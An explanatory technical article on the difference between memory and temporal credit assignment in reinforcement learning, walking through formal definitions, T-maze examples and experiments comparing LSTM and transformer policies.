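# Memory length and credit-assignment length in recurrent and transformer reinforcement-learning policies

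## What are memory and credit assignment in a learning agent?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The agent acts, its environment returns a new observation and a reward, and over many repetitions the agent shifts towards the actions that bring in more reward. This gets hard in two ways when the events that matter lie far apart in time. The agent needs memory when its current decision depends on something it observed long ago and can no longer see. It needs temporal credit assignment when a reward arrives long after the action that led to it, and the agent has to work out which of its many earlier actions that was. A task can require either one without the other, though many of the tasks researchers have used to test one turn out to test both.

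### Reward, value and one step of learning

The quantity an agent tries to maximise is the return, which in the simplest case is the sum of all rewards from now until the end of the episode (one run of the task, such as one game or one trip through a maze). Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, mostly use a discounted version:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

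Here $\gamma$, the discount rate, is a number between 0 and 1, and a reward $k$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^{k-1}$. A reward 100 steps ahead keeps about 37% of its value with $\gamma = 0.99$, but only about 0.003% with $\gamma = 0.9$. Setting $\gamma$ too low can therefore give a distant reward almost no weight in the agent's objective, regardless of how well the agent learns.

A policy is the agent's rule for acting, which gives the probability of each action in each situation. The value of a situation under a given policy is the return the agent can expect from there on. Each action in a situation can also have a value. Accurate action values are hard to get, but an agent that has them doesn't need to look ahead. It can pick the action with the highest value, because that value already accounts for all the delayed consequences.

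Temporal-difference learning does this by correcting each estimate with the help of the next one. After moving from situation $S_t$ to $S_{t+1}$ and receiving a reward, the agent makes the update

$$V(S_t) \leftarrow V(S_t) + \alpha\,[R_{t+1} + \gamma V(S_{t+1}) - V(S_t)]$$

where $V$ is the current estimate of value and $\alpha$ sets how far to move it. The part in brackets is the temporal-difference error, the gap between the old estimate and a slightly better-informed one.

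The textbook's chapter on the method, *Temporal-Difference Learning*, uses a drive home from work as its example. The "reward" is the number of minutes that pass, so the values are predictions of the time still to go, and there is no discount. The driver leaves the office expecting a 30-minute trip. Five minutes later, at the car, it is raining, and the driver now expects another 35 minutes. With $\alpha = 1/2$ the office estimate becomes

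$$30 + \tfrac{1}{2}(5 + 35 - 30) = 35.$$

The driver has learned something before getting home. Later in the same trip, the driver leaves the highway expecting 15 more minutes, but ten minutes after that is stuck behind a truck with 10 still to go. The same rule raises the highway-exit estimate from 15 to 17.5. The trip ends up taking 43 minutes, but the truck has had no effect on the office estimate. That will take further trips, because the one-step rule passes information from each situation only to the one before it. This is the credit-assignment problem in its simplest form, and it is a small nuisance over five stages but a serious obstacle over 500 steps with an imperfect estimate at each.

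The alternative, which the chapter calls a Monte Carlo method, is to wait for the actual outcome and correct every estimate against it. That would move the office estimate halfway from 30 to 43 in one update. The new estimate would also reflect any bad luck that day, probably including the truck.

### Why hidden information calls for memory

The update above assumes that the agent knows what situation it is in. The textbook model of such a task is a Markov decision process, where the current state and action determine the probabilities of what comes next, so knowing the past doesn't improve the prediction. In many tasks, though, the current observation doesn't reveal everything that matters for the next decision. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) calls such a task a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP)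 and gives the example of a robot in a large office building where one corridor looks much like another.

A robot that maps its latest observation to an action will do the same thing in every corridor that looks the same. Kaelbling and colleagues note that some randomness helps a little, because the robot will then sometimes choose the right action in the right place. To do well, it has to use what it saw and did earlier. The full record of what an agent has observed and done so far in the episode is called the history.

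The history contains everything the agent could know from experience, but it grows with every step and never repeats. Ideally, the agent would keep a compact summary that predicts the future as well as the full history does. For practical reasons, Sutton and Barto also want the agent to compute each new summary from the previous one, the latest action and the latest observation.

A classical solution is the belief state, a list of probabilities over the possible true situations. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a robot in a row of four squares. The third square is the goal, and the other three look identical. The robot is equally likely to start in any of those three, and its moves succeed nine times in ten (otherwise it goes the opposite way). It moves east and doesn't see the goal. The probabilities for squares one, two and four are now 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. It moves east again,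 still doesn't see the goal, and the probabilities become 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. The observation was the same both times, so the robot needs the accumulated record to infer that it has probably overshot and should turn round.

Computing a belief state requires a complete model of the environment, which a learning agent usually lacks. The agent could instead keep a fixed number of recent observations and actions. This is easy, but it fails when the relevant observation is older than the limit. The agent could also learn what to keep.

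### How a neural network carries the past forward

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, called weights. To train it with gradients, a computer calculates how the error on some examples (here, for instance, the temporal-difference error) would change if each weight changed slightly. The list of these sensitivities is the gradient. The computer then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times.

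A recurrent network adds a hidden state, a fixed-size list of numbers that it recomputes at every step from the previous hidden state and the new observation. The network then stores information both in its activations, which reflect recent inputs, and in its weights, which change slowly with experience (*Long Short-Term Memory*). In a maze with a signpost, the hidden state holds the fact that the sign in this episode pointed north, while the weights hold the lesson, learned over many episodes, that signposts are worth remembering.

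Learning that lesson is the hard part because the error shows up late, when the agent takes the wrong turn. Backpropagation through time must carry the gradient from there back through every update of the hidden state to the moment when the sign was visible. In a plain recurrent network, each step back multiplies the signal by some factor. If the factor is typically 0.9, about half a percent of the signal is left after 50 steps; if it is 1.1, the signal has grown more than a hundredfold. According to the same introductory page, the older training methods could reach back 10 to 12 steps.

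Long short-term memory, or LSTM, is a recurrent design that attacks this directly. It contains memory cells whose contents carry over from one step to the next by simple addition:

$$c_t = f_t\,c_{t-1} + i_t\,g_t$$

Here $c_t$ is the content of the cell, $g_t$ is the new information that could be added to it, and $f_t$ and $i_t$ are gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network recomputes at each step. When the forget gate $f_t$ is near 1 and the input gate $i_t$ is near 0, the cell keeps its content, and the error signal passes back through it almost undiminished. An output gate controls when the content affects the rest of the network. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) is simpler. It has no separate cell, and a gate sets how much of the old hidden state to keep and how much to overwrite.

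A transformer policy stores a representation of each earlier step and reads these representations directly through a mechanism called attention when it acts. It scores how well each stored step matches the current step's query, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average. It can therefore retrieve an observation from 1,000 steps ago in a single read, whereas a recurrent network would have to preserve that observation through 1,000 updates. However, the transformer can't read anything older than its context window, the stretch of history available to it. A recurrent policy has no such cutoff, but it has to fit everything it will need later into a hidden state of fixed size.

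All of these designs carry observations forward in time without replacing the rule that propagates reward backward, so an agent with an LSTM or a transformer can still learn from the same temporal-difference update as the driver.

### One safe, two distances

*When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, a plain-language summary by the Montreal AI institute Mila of a 2023 research paper, uses two cases about a safe to distinguish memory from credit assignment. In one, Alice remembers a passcode she set a month ago and uses it to open a safe full of money. She needs a month of memory, but the reward comes immediately after she uses the passcode, so it is clear which action led to it.

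Bob picks up a key, which he can always see from then on, and a month later he opens a safe full of money. He doesn't need to remember anything, because he can see at every moment that he has the key. But he got no reward for picking it up until a month later, and a learner who didn't already know what keys are for would have to connect the money with that one act rather than with anything done since. The slides for Ni, Ma and colleagues (2023) give Alice a memory length of one month and a credit-assignment length of one day, and Bob a memory length of one day and a credit-assignment length of one month.

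Alice's task requires only long memory because she is given the passcode. If she first had to go out of her way to find it, with no immediate benefit, getting the code would be like picking up Bob's key, and the task would require both long memory and long-term credit assignment. Many realistic tasks are like this, since gathering information early rarely brings a reward until much later.

The two are also easy to confuse because what is worth remembering depends on later rewards, and crediting an old action requires some record that it happened, as Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023) mention in passing in *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*. A recurrent network also has a credit-assignment problem within its memory, since training has to trace a late error back to something the network should have stored much earlier. Solving that problem changes what the hidden state keeps, whereas working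 out that picking up a key was a good idea changes what the agent does.

### From a T-maze to the transformer question

Credit assignment was named as a topic before memory was; Ni and colleagues trace it to Marvin Minsky in 1961 and Richard Sutton in 1984. Bakker's *Reinforcement Learning with Long Short-Term Memory* (2001) gave an early demonstration of long memory in a reinforcement-learning agent. It tested the agent in a T-maze, a corridor that ends in a junction. At the start, the agent sees a "road sign", one of two codes, which indicates whether the goal lies north or south. The corridor looks the same along its whole length, and the junction looks the same in every episode. The correct turn earns a reward of 4, while a wrong turn or standing still earns a reward of −0.1.

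Bakker varied the corridor from 5 to 70 steps and trained ten agents at each length. The LSTM agents, which had three memory cells, succeeded in every run up to length 50 and then gradually got worse. Two other kinds of agent failed at much shorter lengths. One used a plain recurrent network trained by backpropagation through time, and the other used a lookup table with one extra bit that the agent could switch on and off. The maze requires only one bit of storage, so lack of capacity can't explain the table's failure. Bakker's explanation was that the table computes no gradient with respect to past events, which makes "credit assignment less directed", where credit assignment means finding out what to store.

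In a harder test, the agent had to balance a pole on a cart. In one mode the two controls pushed left and right, and in the other they were swapped. The agent could see the mode only for the first 50 steps. Two of the ten LSTM agents learned to balance the pole indefinitely in both modes, after an average of 6.25 million training steps. The other eight balanced it for hundreds or thousands of steps. The plain recurrent network never kept it balanced past the point where the mode signal disappeared.

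The LSTM agent could clearly remember, but it is less obvious how much else the T-maze required. Bakker's corridor gives no reward for progress towards the junction, so the benefit of an early step in the right direction doesn't appear until the end. Ni and colleagues class the task as long in both memory and credit assignment, so an agent that fails it could be failing at either.

*Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019) tests memory and credit assignment separately. The suite, called bsuite, is a set of small diagnostic tasks, each aimed at one ability. In "memory length", the agent sees a single bit at the first step, and only its last action counts, which must match the bit. In "umbrella length", only the first decision matters, and a long run of irrelevant variables separates it from the outcome. Both tasks scale up to 100 steps.

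DQN, a value-learning agent whose network sees only the current observation, did quite well on the credit-assignment tasks and extremely poorly on the memory tasks. Of the baseline agents, only one with a recurrent network beat random guessing on the memory tasks, and it typically did worse than DQN on everything else. This is decent evidence that memory and credit assignment are different abilities, although the two agents also used different learning algorithms, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the recurrent network. However, the summary tables in the appendix of Osband and colleagues list "credit assignment" as the issue behind both memory tasks, which may just be a slip.

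By 2023 transformers had done well in many kinds of reinforcement learning, but it was unclear why. Ni and colleagues asked whether they helped by remembering better or by assigning credit better. Popular benchmarks couldn't separate the two explanations, because Atari games and the simulated robots of MuJoCo require little of either ability, while other tasks, such as fetching a key early to open a door later, require both. The field also had no rigorous definition of memory length or credit-assignment length, so Ni and colleagues first defined them. They then found that transformers extend memory but do not improve long-term credit assignment.

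## How are memory length and credit-assignment length defined?

In the story of the two safes, both distances are easy to read off. To measure them in any task, Ni and colleagues start from the history at step $t$, which they write as

$$h_{1:t} = (o_1, \dots, o_t,\; a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}).$$

Here $o$ is an observation, $a$ is an action, and the horizon $T$ is the number of steps in an episode. The last $n$ steps of the history are written $h_{t-n+1:t}$. For $n = 1$ this is only the current observation, and for $n = 2$ it is the last two observations and the action between them. Each memory length is the smallest $n$ for which discarding everything older does not change some quantity.

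### Four memory lengths

The reward memory length $m_{\text{reward}}$ is the smallest $n$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,r_t \mid h_{t-n+1:t},\; a_t\,\right] \;=\; \mathbb{E}\left[\,r_t \mid h_{1:t},\; a_t\,\right]$$

for every step, history and action. In words, the last $n$ steps predict the expected reward as well as the full history does.

The transition memory length $m_{\text{transit}}$ is the smallest $n$ such that, given the last $n$ steps and the current action, older history does not improve the prediction of the next observation $o_{t+1}$. If observations include an object's position but not its velocity, this length is typically 2, because two successive positions give the velocity.

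The policy memory length $l_{\text{mem}}(\pi)$ of a policy $\pi$ is the smallest $n$ such that the policy's action probabilities depend only on the last $n$ steps. This can be much less than the policy's context length $l_{\text{ctx}}(\pi)$, the number of steps it takes as input. A transformer policy that takes 1,000 steps as input but uses only the last two to choose actions has a context length of 1,000 and a policy memory length of 2.

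The value memory length $l_{\text{value}}(\pi)$ is the smallest $n$ for which the last $n$ steps are enough to predict the action value $Q^\pi(h_{1:t}, a_t)$, which is the expected return from taking $a_t$ now and following $\pi$ afterwards.

You can often work out the reward and transition lengths from the rules of a task. The policy and value lengths are harder to find because the policy of interest is the best one, which may be unknown.

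### A bound on how much memory the best policy needs

Ni and colleagues get around this with a theorem. Among the optimal policies, take one with the shortest policy memory length and call it $\pi^*$. Then

$$l_{\text{mem}}(\pi^*) \;\le\; l_{\text{value}}(\pi^*) \;\le\; \max(m_{\text{reward}}, m_{\text{transit}}).$$

The definition has to take the shortest length because an optimal policy can use more history than it needs. For instance, it might use an irrelevant early observation to choose between two equally good actions.

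The proof has two parts. The first writes out the value as a sum of expected rewards and checks how far back each ingredient reaches. The current reward needs the last $m_{\text{reward}}$ steps and the next observation needs the last $m_{\text{transit}}$. The next action needs $l_{\text{mem}}(\pi)$ steps, but one of those is the step that hasn't happened yet, so it reaches back only $l_{\text{mem}}(\pi) - 1$ steps from now. Ingredients further in the future reach back less far. For any policy, then,

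$$l_{\text{value}}(\pi) \le \max(m_{\text{reward}}, m_{\text{transit}}, l_{\text{mem}}(\pi) - 1).$$

The second part proves by contradiction that $l_{\text{mem}}(\pi^*) \le l_{\text{value}}(\pi^*)$. Suppose the values depended on a shorter window than the policy does. A new policy could then use only that shorter window and pick the action with the highest value. Acting greedily on a policy's true values never does worse than the policy itself, so the new policy would also be optimal. This contradicts the fact that $\pi^*$ has the shortest memory of any optimal policy.

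Together, the two parts give $l_{\text{mem}}(\pi^*) \le \max(m_{\text{reward}}, m_{\text{transit}}, l_{\text{mem}}(\pi^*) - 1)$. A number can't be less than or equal to itself minus one, so $l_{\text{mem}}(\pi^*)$ is at most the larger of the other two terms, which proves the theorem. In a Markov decision process, both task lengths are at most 1, which gives the familiar result that an optimal policy needs only the current state.

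Memory length is also related to how hard a task is to learn. *Quantifying Memory Use in Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Range* (2025) cites a result by Efroni and colleagues that, for tasks where the last $m$ steps reveal the hidden state, the bound on how much experience an agent needs grows exponentially with $m$.

### Credit-assignment length

The traditional account of credit assignment looks backward from a reward to the actions that contributed to it. Ni and colleagues look forward from an action and count the steps until its advantage shows up in the rewards. They define the expected sum of the next $n$ rewards as

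$$G_n^\pi(h_{1:t}, a_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r_{t+n-1} \mid h_{1:t}, a_t\right],$$

where the agent takes $a_t$ and then follows $\pi$. With $n = 1$ this is the immediate reward. When $n$ covers the rest of the episode, it is the action value.

An action is greedy if it has the highest action value. The credit-assignment length of a history, $c(h_{1:t}; \pi)$, is the smallest $n$ at which some greedy action has a strictly larger $G_n^\pi$ than every non-greedy action. Such an $n$ always exists, because a greedy action by definition has the largest sum when the sum runs to the end of the episode.

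For a whole policy, the length is the worst case over all the histories that the policy can actually run into:

$$c(\pi) = \max_{h} c(h; \pi).$$

A task's credit-assignment length is the smallest credit-assignment length among its optimal policies, $c^{\mathcal M} = \min_{\pi^*} c(\pi^*)$. The minimum is needed because optimal policies can have different lengths. In a small example by Ni and colleagues, two policies earn the same total reward and differ only in a later choice that doesn't affect that total, yet the correct first action yields more cumulative reward than the alternatives after two steps under one policy and after three under the other.

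Suppose an agent has to walk to a visible goal. If the reward at each step reflects the distance to the goal, one step is enough to identify the best action, so the credit-assignment length is about 1. If the only reward comes at the goal, the length is about the number of steps needed to reach it. Ni and colleagues use these two cases to show that credit-assignment length can change while every memory length stays at 1.

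The definition also relates to temporal-difference learning. If one-step updates run backwards along an episode, a state's credit-assignment length is the number of updates needed before the agent can pick the greedy action there.

### The two T-mazes by hand

The Passive T-Maze has a corridor that runs from position 0 to a junction at position $T - 1$. The agent sees the location of the goal at position 0, where it starts, and can move left, right, up or down. If it hits a wall, it stays where it is. Its reward at each step before the last is

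$$r_t = \frac{\mathbf{1}[x_{t+1} \ge t] - 1}{T - 1},$$

where $x_{t+1}$ is its position after the move and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. An agent that is on schedule gets 0, and one that has fallen behind gets a small penalty. The last reward is 1 if the agent ends at the goal and 0 if it doesn't.

With $T = 5$, the junction is at position 4. At the first step, moving right takes the agent to position 1 and earns 0, while any other move leaves it at position 0 and immediately earns $-1/4$. The rewards are the same at steps two to four. At step five, the correct turn immediately earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The best action therefore earns more than any other with $n = 1$ at every point on the optimal path, so the credit-assignment length is 1.

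The turn at step five depends on the cue the agent saw at step one. A window of four steps covers steps two to five and misses the cue, so the policy memory length is 5. An agent that sees only its current observation can still reach the junction on time, but it has to guess which way to turn, so its expected return is 0.5.

The Active T-Maze puts the cue one step to the left of the agent's starting position. With $T = 6$, the cue is at position 0, the agent starts at position 1 and the junction is again at position 4. The first reward is always 0. At each step $t$ from 2 to 5, the agent receives a reward of $-1/4$ if its position after the move is below $t - 1$. The best plan is to go left to read the cue and then right to the junction. An agent that goes right first can do no better than continue to the junction, wait there and guess.

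| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position needed to avoid a penalty | any | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | – |
| Left first: position after the move | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | goal |
| Left first: reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Right first: position after the move | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | a guess |
| Right first: expected reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The two rows of rewards are identical until the sixth reward, so $G_1$ to $G_5$ are tied and $G_n$ is higher for going left only at $n = 6$. The credit-assignment length is therefore 6, the whole episode. Going back for the cue later doesn't help, because the agent would then fall behind schedule and miss the goal.

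The agent reads the cue at step two and uses it at step six, so the policy memory length here is strictly 5. Ni and colleagues list it as $T$, but the difference is negligible in a 500-step maze. More importantly, moving the cue one square from its position in the passive maze raises the credit-assignment length from 1 to $T$ and leaves the memory length almost unchanged.

These numbers are specific to this reward. The penalty depends on how the agent's position compares with the current time step, so the same move can be penalized at one step but not at another. *MATE* (2026) replaces it with a velocity-based penalty so that the learning signal doesn't depend on the time step.

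### When the bound is loose

The theorem's upper bound is exact in the passive maze, because the last reward depends on the first observation and the optimal policy has to remember it. In other tasks the bound is far too high.

Repeat First is a task from POPGym, a collection of memory tests for reinforcement learning. The agent earns a reward at each step if its action matches the first observation of the episode. The reward memory length is $T$, up to 831 steps in the longest version. But an agent that sees its own previous action can match the first observation once and then keep repeating that action. This policy is optimal and has a memory length of 2, but after a single random action, such as one taken to explore, the agent would keep repeating the mistake. The passive T-maze rules out this shortcut because the agent has to move right all the way down the corridor, so its previous actions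 can't encode the cue.

Another loose case is the decomposable episodic reward. Here the next observation depends only on the current observation and action, and each step earns some number of points, but the agent gets the total only at the end:

$$r_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r'(o_t, a_t).$$

The reward memory length is $T$, since the final reward depends on every step. The credit-assignment length is also $T$, since no action makes a visible difference before the end. The policy, however, needs at most the current observation. At any step, the points already earned are the same whatever the agent does next, so they drop out of the comparison between actions. At the last step the best action depends only on $o_T$. If the best actions from step $t+1$ onward depend only on their current observations, the same is true at step $t$, and the argument works its way back to the start. (The policy may need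 to know what step it is.)

The values in this task depend on the whole history because they include the points already earned. An agent that learns accurate values would therefore have to remember things its policy doesn't need. Ni and colleagues consider such tasks very challenging in both respects, even though a policy without memory can solve them.

Other kinds of delay affect the two lengths differently. If the reward comes $n$ steps late in an otherwise Markov task, the policy still needs at most one step of memory, but the credit-assignment length is at least $n$. If the action takes effect $n$ steps late, both lengths are at least $n$. If the observation arrives $n$ steps late, the agent needs $n$ steps of memory, but the credit-assignment length may stay short.

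### Known tasks by the two lengths

Ni and colleagues used the definitions to classify about 30 tasks from their own and earlier work. The table lists 13 of them. In the last three columns, $T$ means the full episode, and "long" and "short" are relative to it.

| Task | Longest episode | Memory the best policy needs | Upper bound on that memory | Credit-assignment length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory Length: match a bit shown at the start | 100 | $T$ | $T$ | 1 |
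| Passive T-Maze | 1,500 | $T$ | $T$ | 1 |
| Passive Visual Match: see a colour, pick apples, then find the colour | 1,030 | $T$ | $T$ | ≤ 18 |
| Autoencode: watch a sequence of cards and reproduce it in reverse | 311 | $T$ | $T$ | 1 |
| Memory Maze, 15 × 15: collect coloured balls in a given order | 4,000 | long | long | ≤ 225 |
| Repeat First | 831 | 2 | $T$ | 1 |
| MiniGrid-Memory, 17 × 17: look at an object, then find its match | 1,445 | ≤ 51 | $T$ | ≤ 51 |
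| Bakker's T-maze | 70 | $T$ | $T$ | $T$ |
| Active T-Maze | 500 | $T$ | $T$ | $T$ |
| Key-to-Door: pick up a key, pick apples, then open a door | 530 | short | $T$ | $T$ |
| Episodic MuJoCo: control a simulated robot and get the total reward at the end | 1,000 | 1 | $T$ | $T$ |
| Umbrella Length: one early choice decides the outcome | 100 | 1 | 1 | $T$ |
| PyBullet with only positions visible: control a simulated robot | 1,000 | 2 | 2 | short |

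The main difference between Bakker's maze and the Passive T-Maze is that Bakker's has no penalty for moving left in the corridor. This alone raises the credit-assignment length from 1 to about $T$.

Episode length is a poor guide to memory length. In MiniGrid-Memory, for example, an episode can last 1,445 steps, but the best policy needs to walk at most 51, three times the side of the maze. An agent that solves the task may therefore have shown a memory of only 51 steps.

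Umbrella Length is the only task in the table with long credit assignment and a short upper bound on memory. The memory bound is short because the early choice stays visible in every later observation, like Bob's key. In Key-to-Door, the final reward depends on whether the agent picked up the key in the first phase, so the reward memory length is $T$. Tests that isolate long-term credit assignment are apparently rarer than tests that isolate memory. The Active T-Maze requires both, so a failure suggests a credit-assignment problem only if the same agent has already shown that it can remember for that long.

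Ni and colleagues estimated all of these figures by hand from the rules of each task, and some are rough. For example, they class the memory requirement as short for the PyBullet version that shows only velocities, because recent velocities approximately reveal the positions. But their definitions require exact equality, and it isn't obvious that a short window would satisfy that.

### What the lengths leave out

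Memory length measures how far back the agent has to remember, regardless of how much information it has to store. The Passive T-Maze requires the agent to remember one bit, while the largest version of Autoencode requires it to remember the order of the cards in several decks. At the same horizon, both tasks would still have a memory length of $T$ and a credit-assignment length of 1.

The lengths also don't account for noise. A maze called TMaze Long has the same entries in the classification as a version with random numbers added to every observation, although an agent in the second maze has to learn to pick out the cue from the noise.

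The definitions use expected rewards, so they ignore differences in the reward's variance. Suppose a cue at the start decides whether the final reward is certainly 0 or a coin toss between +1 and −1. The expected reward is 0 in both cases, so the cue doesn't count towards the reward memory length. *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade* (2025) restates the definition as full independence of the reward from older history, under which the cue would count. An agent that maximises expected return doesn't need this cue, but the coin toss would still make its value estimates noisier. The apples in Key-to-Door add similar noise, because they give the agent many rewards unrelated to the key.

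A credit-assignment length of 1 means the signal is immediate, but it can be very weak. In a Passive T-Maze of 1,500 steps, the immediate penalty for falling behind is 1/1,499, or about 0.0007. The definition also records only the first step at which the best action is ahead. If the best action earns +1, then −2, then +5, and the alternative earns nothing, the length is 1, even though an agent that compared total rewards over two steps would choose wrongly.

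A single length doesn't show which steps within the window matter. *Synthetic POMDPs to Challenge Memory-Augmented RL* (2025) replaces the length with a set of past steps that together are enough to predict the next observation and reward. At the end of the five-step passive maze, that set could be steps one and five. The memory length would be 5 both there and in a task where all five steps matter.

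Finally, calculating the lengths takes a lot of compute. A direct check must compare all possible histories, and with four actions there are about 275 billion action sequences before the last decision of a 20-step episode. Calculating a task's credit-assignment length also requires an optimal policy. This is why some entries in the classification are just "long" or "short".

### Credit for actions and credit for memories

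The Passive T-Maze has a credit-assignment length of 1 even when the maze is 1,500 steps long, although training a recurrent policy still requires linking the final error to the cue many steps earlier. The definition doesn't count those steps because it compares only the actions available in the task, such as moving left or right, and updating the hidden state isn't one of them.

In *Learning What to Remember* (2026), a model processes a stream of material and rewrites a memory as it goes. The rewritten memory is the action, and its return is the sum of the memory's usefulness from that point to the end of the stream.

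We can do something similar by hand in the five-step passive maze by giving the agent a one-bit notepad that it can always see, and letting it choose at each step what to write as well as where to move. The policy then needs only its current observation, because the note shows which way to turn at the junction. But writing the correct note at step one doesn't affect the reward until step five, so the credit-assignment length rises from 1 to 5, which was the memory length without the notepad.

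### The correlation horizon

Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling the Complexity of Memory in RL Agents*, use one measure where Ni and colleagues use several. They consider an event that starts at step $t_e$ and lasts $\Delta t$ further steps, and a later decision at step $t_r$ that depends on it. The correlation horizon is

$$\xi = t_r - t_e - \Delta t + 1.$$

In the five-step passive maze, the event occurs at step one, lasts a single step ($\Delta t = 0$) and matters at step five, so $\xi = 5$, the same as the policy memory length.

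They then compare $\xi$ with the agent's context length $K$, the number of steps it can process at once. If $\xi \le K$, the task tests what they call short-term memory, and if $\xi > K$, it tests long-term memory. The same maze can therefore be a short-term task for one agent and a long-term task for another. *Divide-and-Remember* (2026), a paper on robot control, makes the same distinction using the terms of Ni and colleagues. It says a policy has a memory problem exactly when its context is shorter than the task's memory length.

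The two frameworks define the context length of a recurrent network differently, but only as a matter of convention. Ni and colleagues treat it as unlimited, because the hidden state can in principle carry information from any earlier step. Cherepanov and colleagues set $K = 1$, because the network takes in one step at a time, and treat the hidden state as a mechanism that lets it use information from before that step.

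A task can contain many pairs of events and decisions, and Cherepanov and colleagues keep the whole set of horizons, which is useful when designing a test. In a version of MiniGrid-Memory where corridor length varies, the horizons run from 7 to 22. An agent with a context of 14 steps can solve the shorter corridors without any long-term memory, and its average score may hide its failure on the longer ones. A test of long-term memory alone needs a context shorter than the smallest horizon, which here means at most 6 steps.

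The measure works less well for credit assignment. Its formula covers only decisions that depend on past events, not rewards that depend on past decisions, although Cherepanov and colleagues state that they treat memory and credit assignment as one because both are dependencies between events at different times. By their corollary, every correlation horizon in a Markov decision process is 1. Umbrella Length is such a process, so it gets a horizon of 1 despite a credit-assignment length of up to 100. The active maze with $T = 6$ gets a horizon of 5, since the agent reads the cue at step two and uses it at step six. The five-step passive maze has the same horizon, so the measure doesn't reflect the difficulty of learning to fetch the cue.

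Neither framework measures the need to forget. *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Endless T-Maze, in which the agent goes through a series of corridors and gets a new cue at the start of each. Only the latest cue matters. If all the corridors have the same length, each decision depends on a cue equally far back, but from the second corridor on the agent also has to replace an outdated cue.

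## What happens when experiments vary one length at a time?

Ni and colleagues varied credit assignment while holding memory nearly fixed by running two kinds of agent in both the Passive and the Active T-Maze. One agent processed its history with an LSTM and the other with a small GPT-2-style transformer. Both networks had a hidden size of 128 and received the entire episode as context, so nothing the transformer needed fell outside its context window.

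Both agents learned by double deep Q-learning. A network estimates the value of each action, temporal-difference updates correct the estimates, and a second network helps keep them from being too high. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes takes a random one to explore. Each agent trained until its performance levelled off, up to a limit of 10 million steps. The results are averages over 10 runs with different random seeds.

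### The two mazes

In the passive maze, the transformer solved every length Ni and colleagues tried, from 50 steps to 1,500. The LSTM started to fail at 250 steps, where its average return fell below the 0.5 that an agent can get by walking to the junction and guessing. Its return stayed positive in the longer mazes, so Ni and colleagues infer in their slides that it reached the junction but didn't remember the cue. One layer worked best for both networks. At 1,500 steps, a run on one GPU took about six days with the transformer and four with the LSTM.

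In the active maze, both the transformer and the LSTM failed at 250 steps. The transformer did clearly better at lengths around 100, and a second layer helped it a lot up to that length. Four layers did about as well as two, or worse, and no number of layers made it succeed in the longer mazes. Extra layers made little difference to the LSTM.

Ni and colleagues attribute the transformer's failure to credit assignment by ruling out two other explanations. Its memory is good enough, since it solves the passive maze at six times the length, and it can reach the junction, since its return is above zero.

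### Apples, keys and robots

Two other tasks, Passive Visual Match and Key-to-Door, take place in a small grid world that the agent sees as images. Ni and colleagues treat them as harder counterparts of the passive and active mazes. The agents learned these tasks with SAC-Discrete, which trains a policy alongside its value estimates but still relies on temporal-difference updates.

In Passive Visual Match, the agent has to remember a colour while it collects apples and then pick that colour out of three. The transformer succeeded slightly more often than the LSTM once the memory length exceeded 120, but its success rate stayed close to the one third expected from guessing. It also collected many more apples than the LSTM. A longer episode contains more apples, so the bonus for the right colour becomes a smaller part of the total reward and the agent has less reason to learn about it. At a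 memory length of 1,000, about 30% of the LSTM runs broke down numerically, and the plots leave them out.

The headline figure of 1,500 steps warrants caution because it comes from a maze with very simple observations and almost no competing rewards. The failure in Passive Visual Match can't be due to a long delay before the reward, because the task's credit-assignment length is at most 18.

In Key-to-Door, where the agent is rewarded for picking up the key only at the end, both the recurrent and transformer agents had low success rates at a credit-assignment length of 250 steps. As in the active maze, the transformer did better than the recurrent agent at around 100 steps, and extra layers helped only up to about 120 steps.

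The PyBullet tasks, which show only a robot's positions or only its velocities, require little memory or credit assignment. When single-layer networks were trained for 1.5 million steps with a 64-step context, the transformer learned more slowly than the LSTM in most of these tasks. Ni and colleagues link this to transformers' tendency to do best with a lot of data.

### Does the active maze isolate credit assignment?

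The argument by elimination has a gap, because fetching the cue pays only if the agent can already use it. Suppose an agent that has read the cue turns the right way with probability $p$, while an agent that hasn't read it guesses. If both walk the corridor without mistakes, going left first is better by

$$\gamma^{T-1}\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

At the start of training, $p$ is about ½, so going to the cue doesn't increase the expected reward. The agent can raise $p$ only by going there often enough to learn what the cue means. In the passive maze, the agent sees the cue in every episode, so it never faces this problem. Success there shows that the transformer can learn to use a cue it always sees, but not that it can learn from the few episodes in which it happened to reach the cue. The credit-assignment length doesn't capture this difficulty because it compares actions under an optimal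 policy, which already uses the cue perfectly.

The reward rule further discourages an untrained agent from making the trip to the cue. If an agent goes left first, one wasted move in the corridor puts it behind schedule, so it receives a small penalty at every remaining step before the junction and misses the goal, whereas an agent that goes right first can lose two steps without penalty and still arrive in time to guess. In principle, Q-learning doesn't attribute the effects of later random moves to the first move, but the agent still gets few examples in which reading the cue led to the goal.

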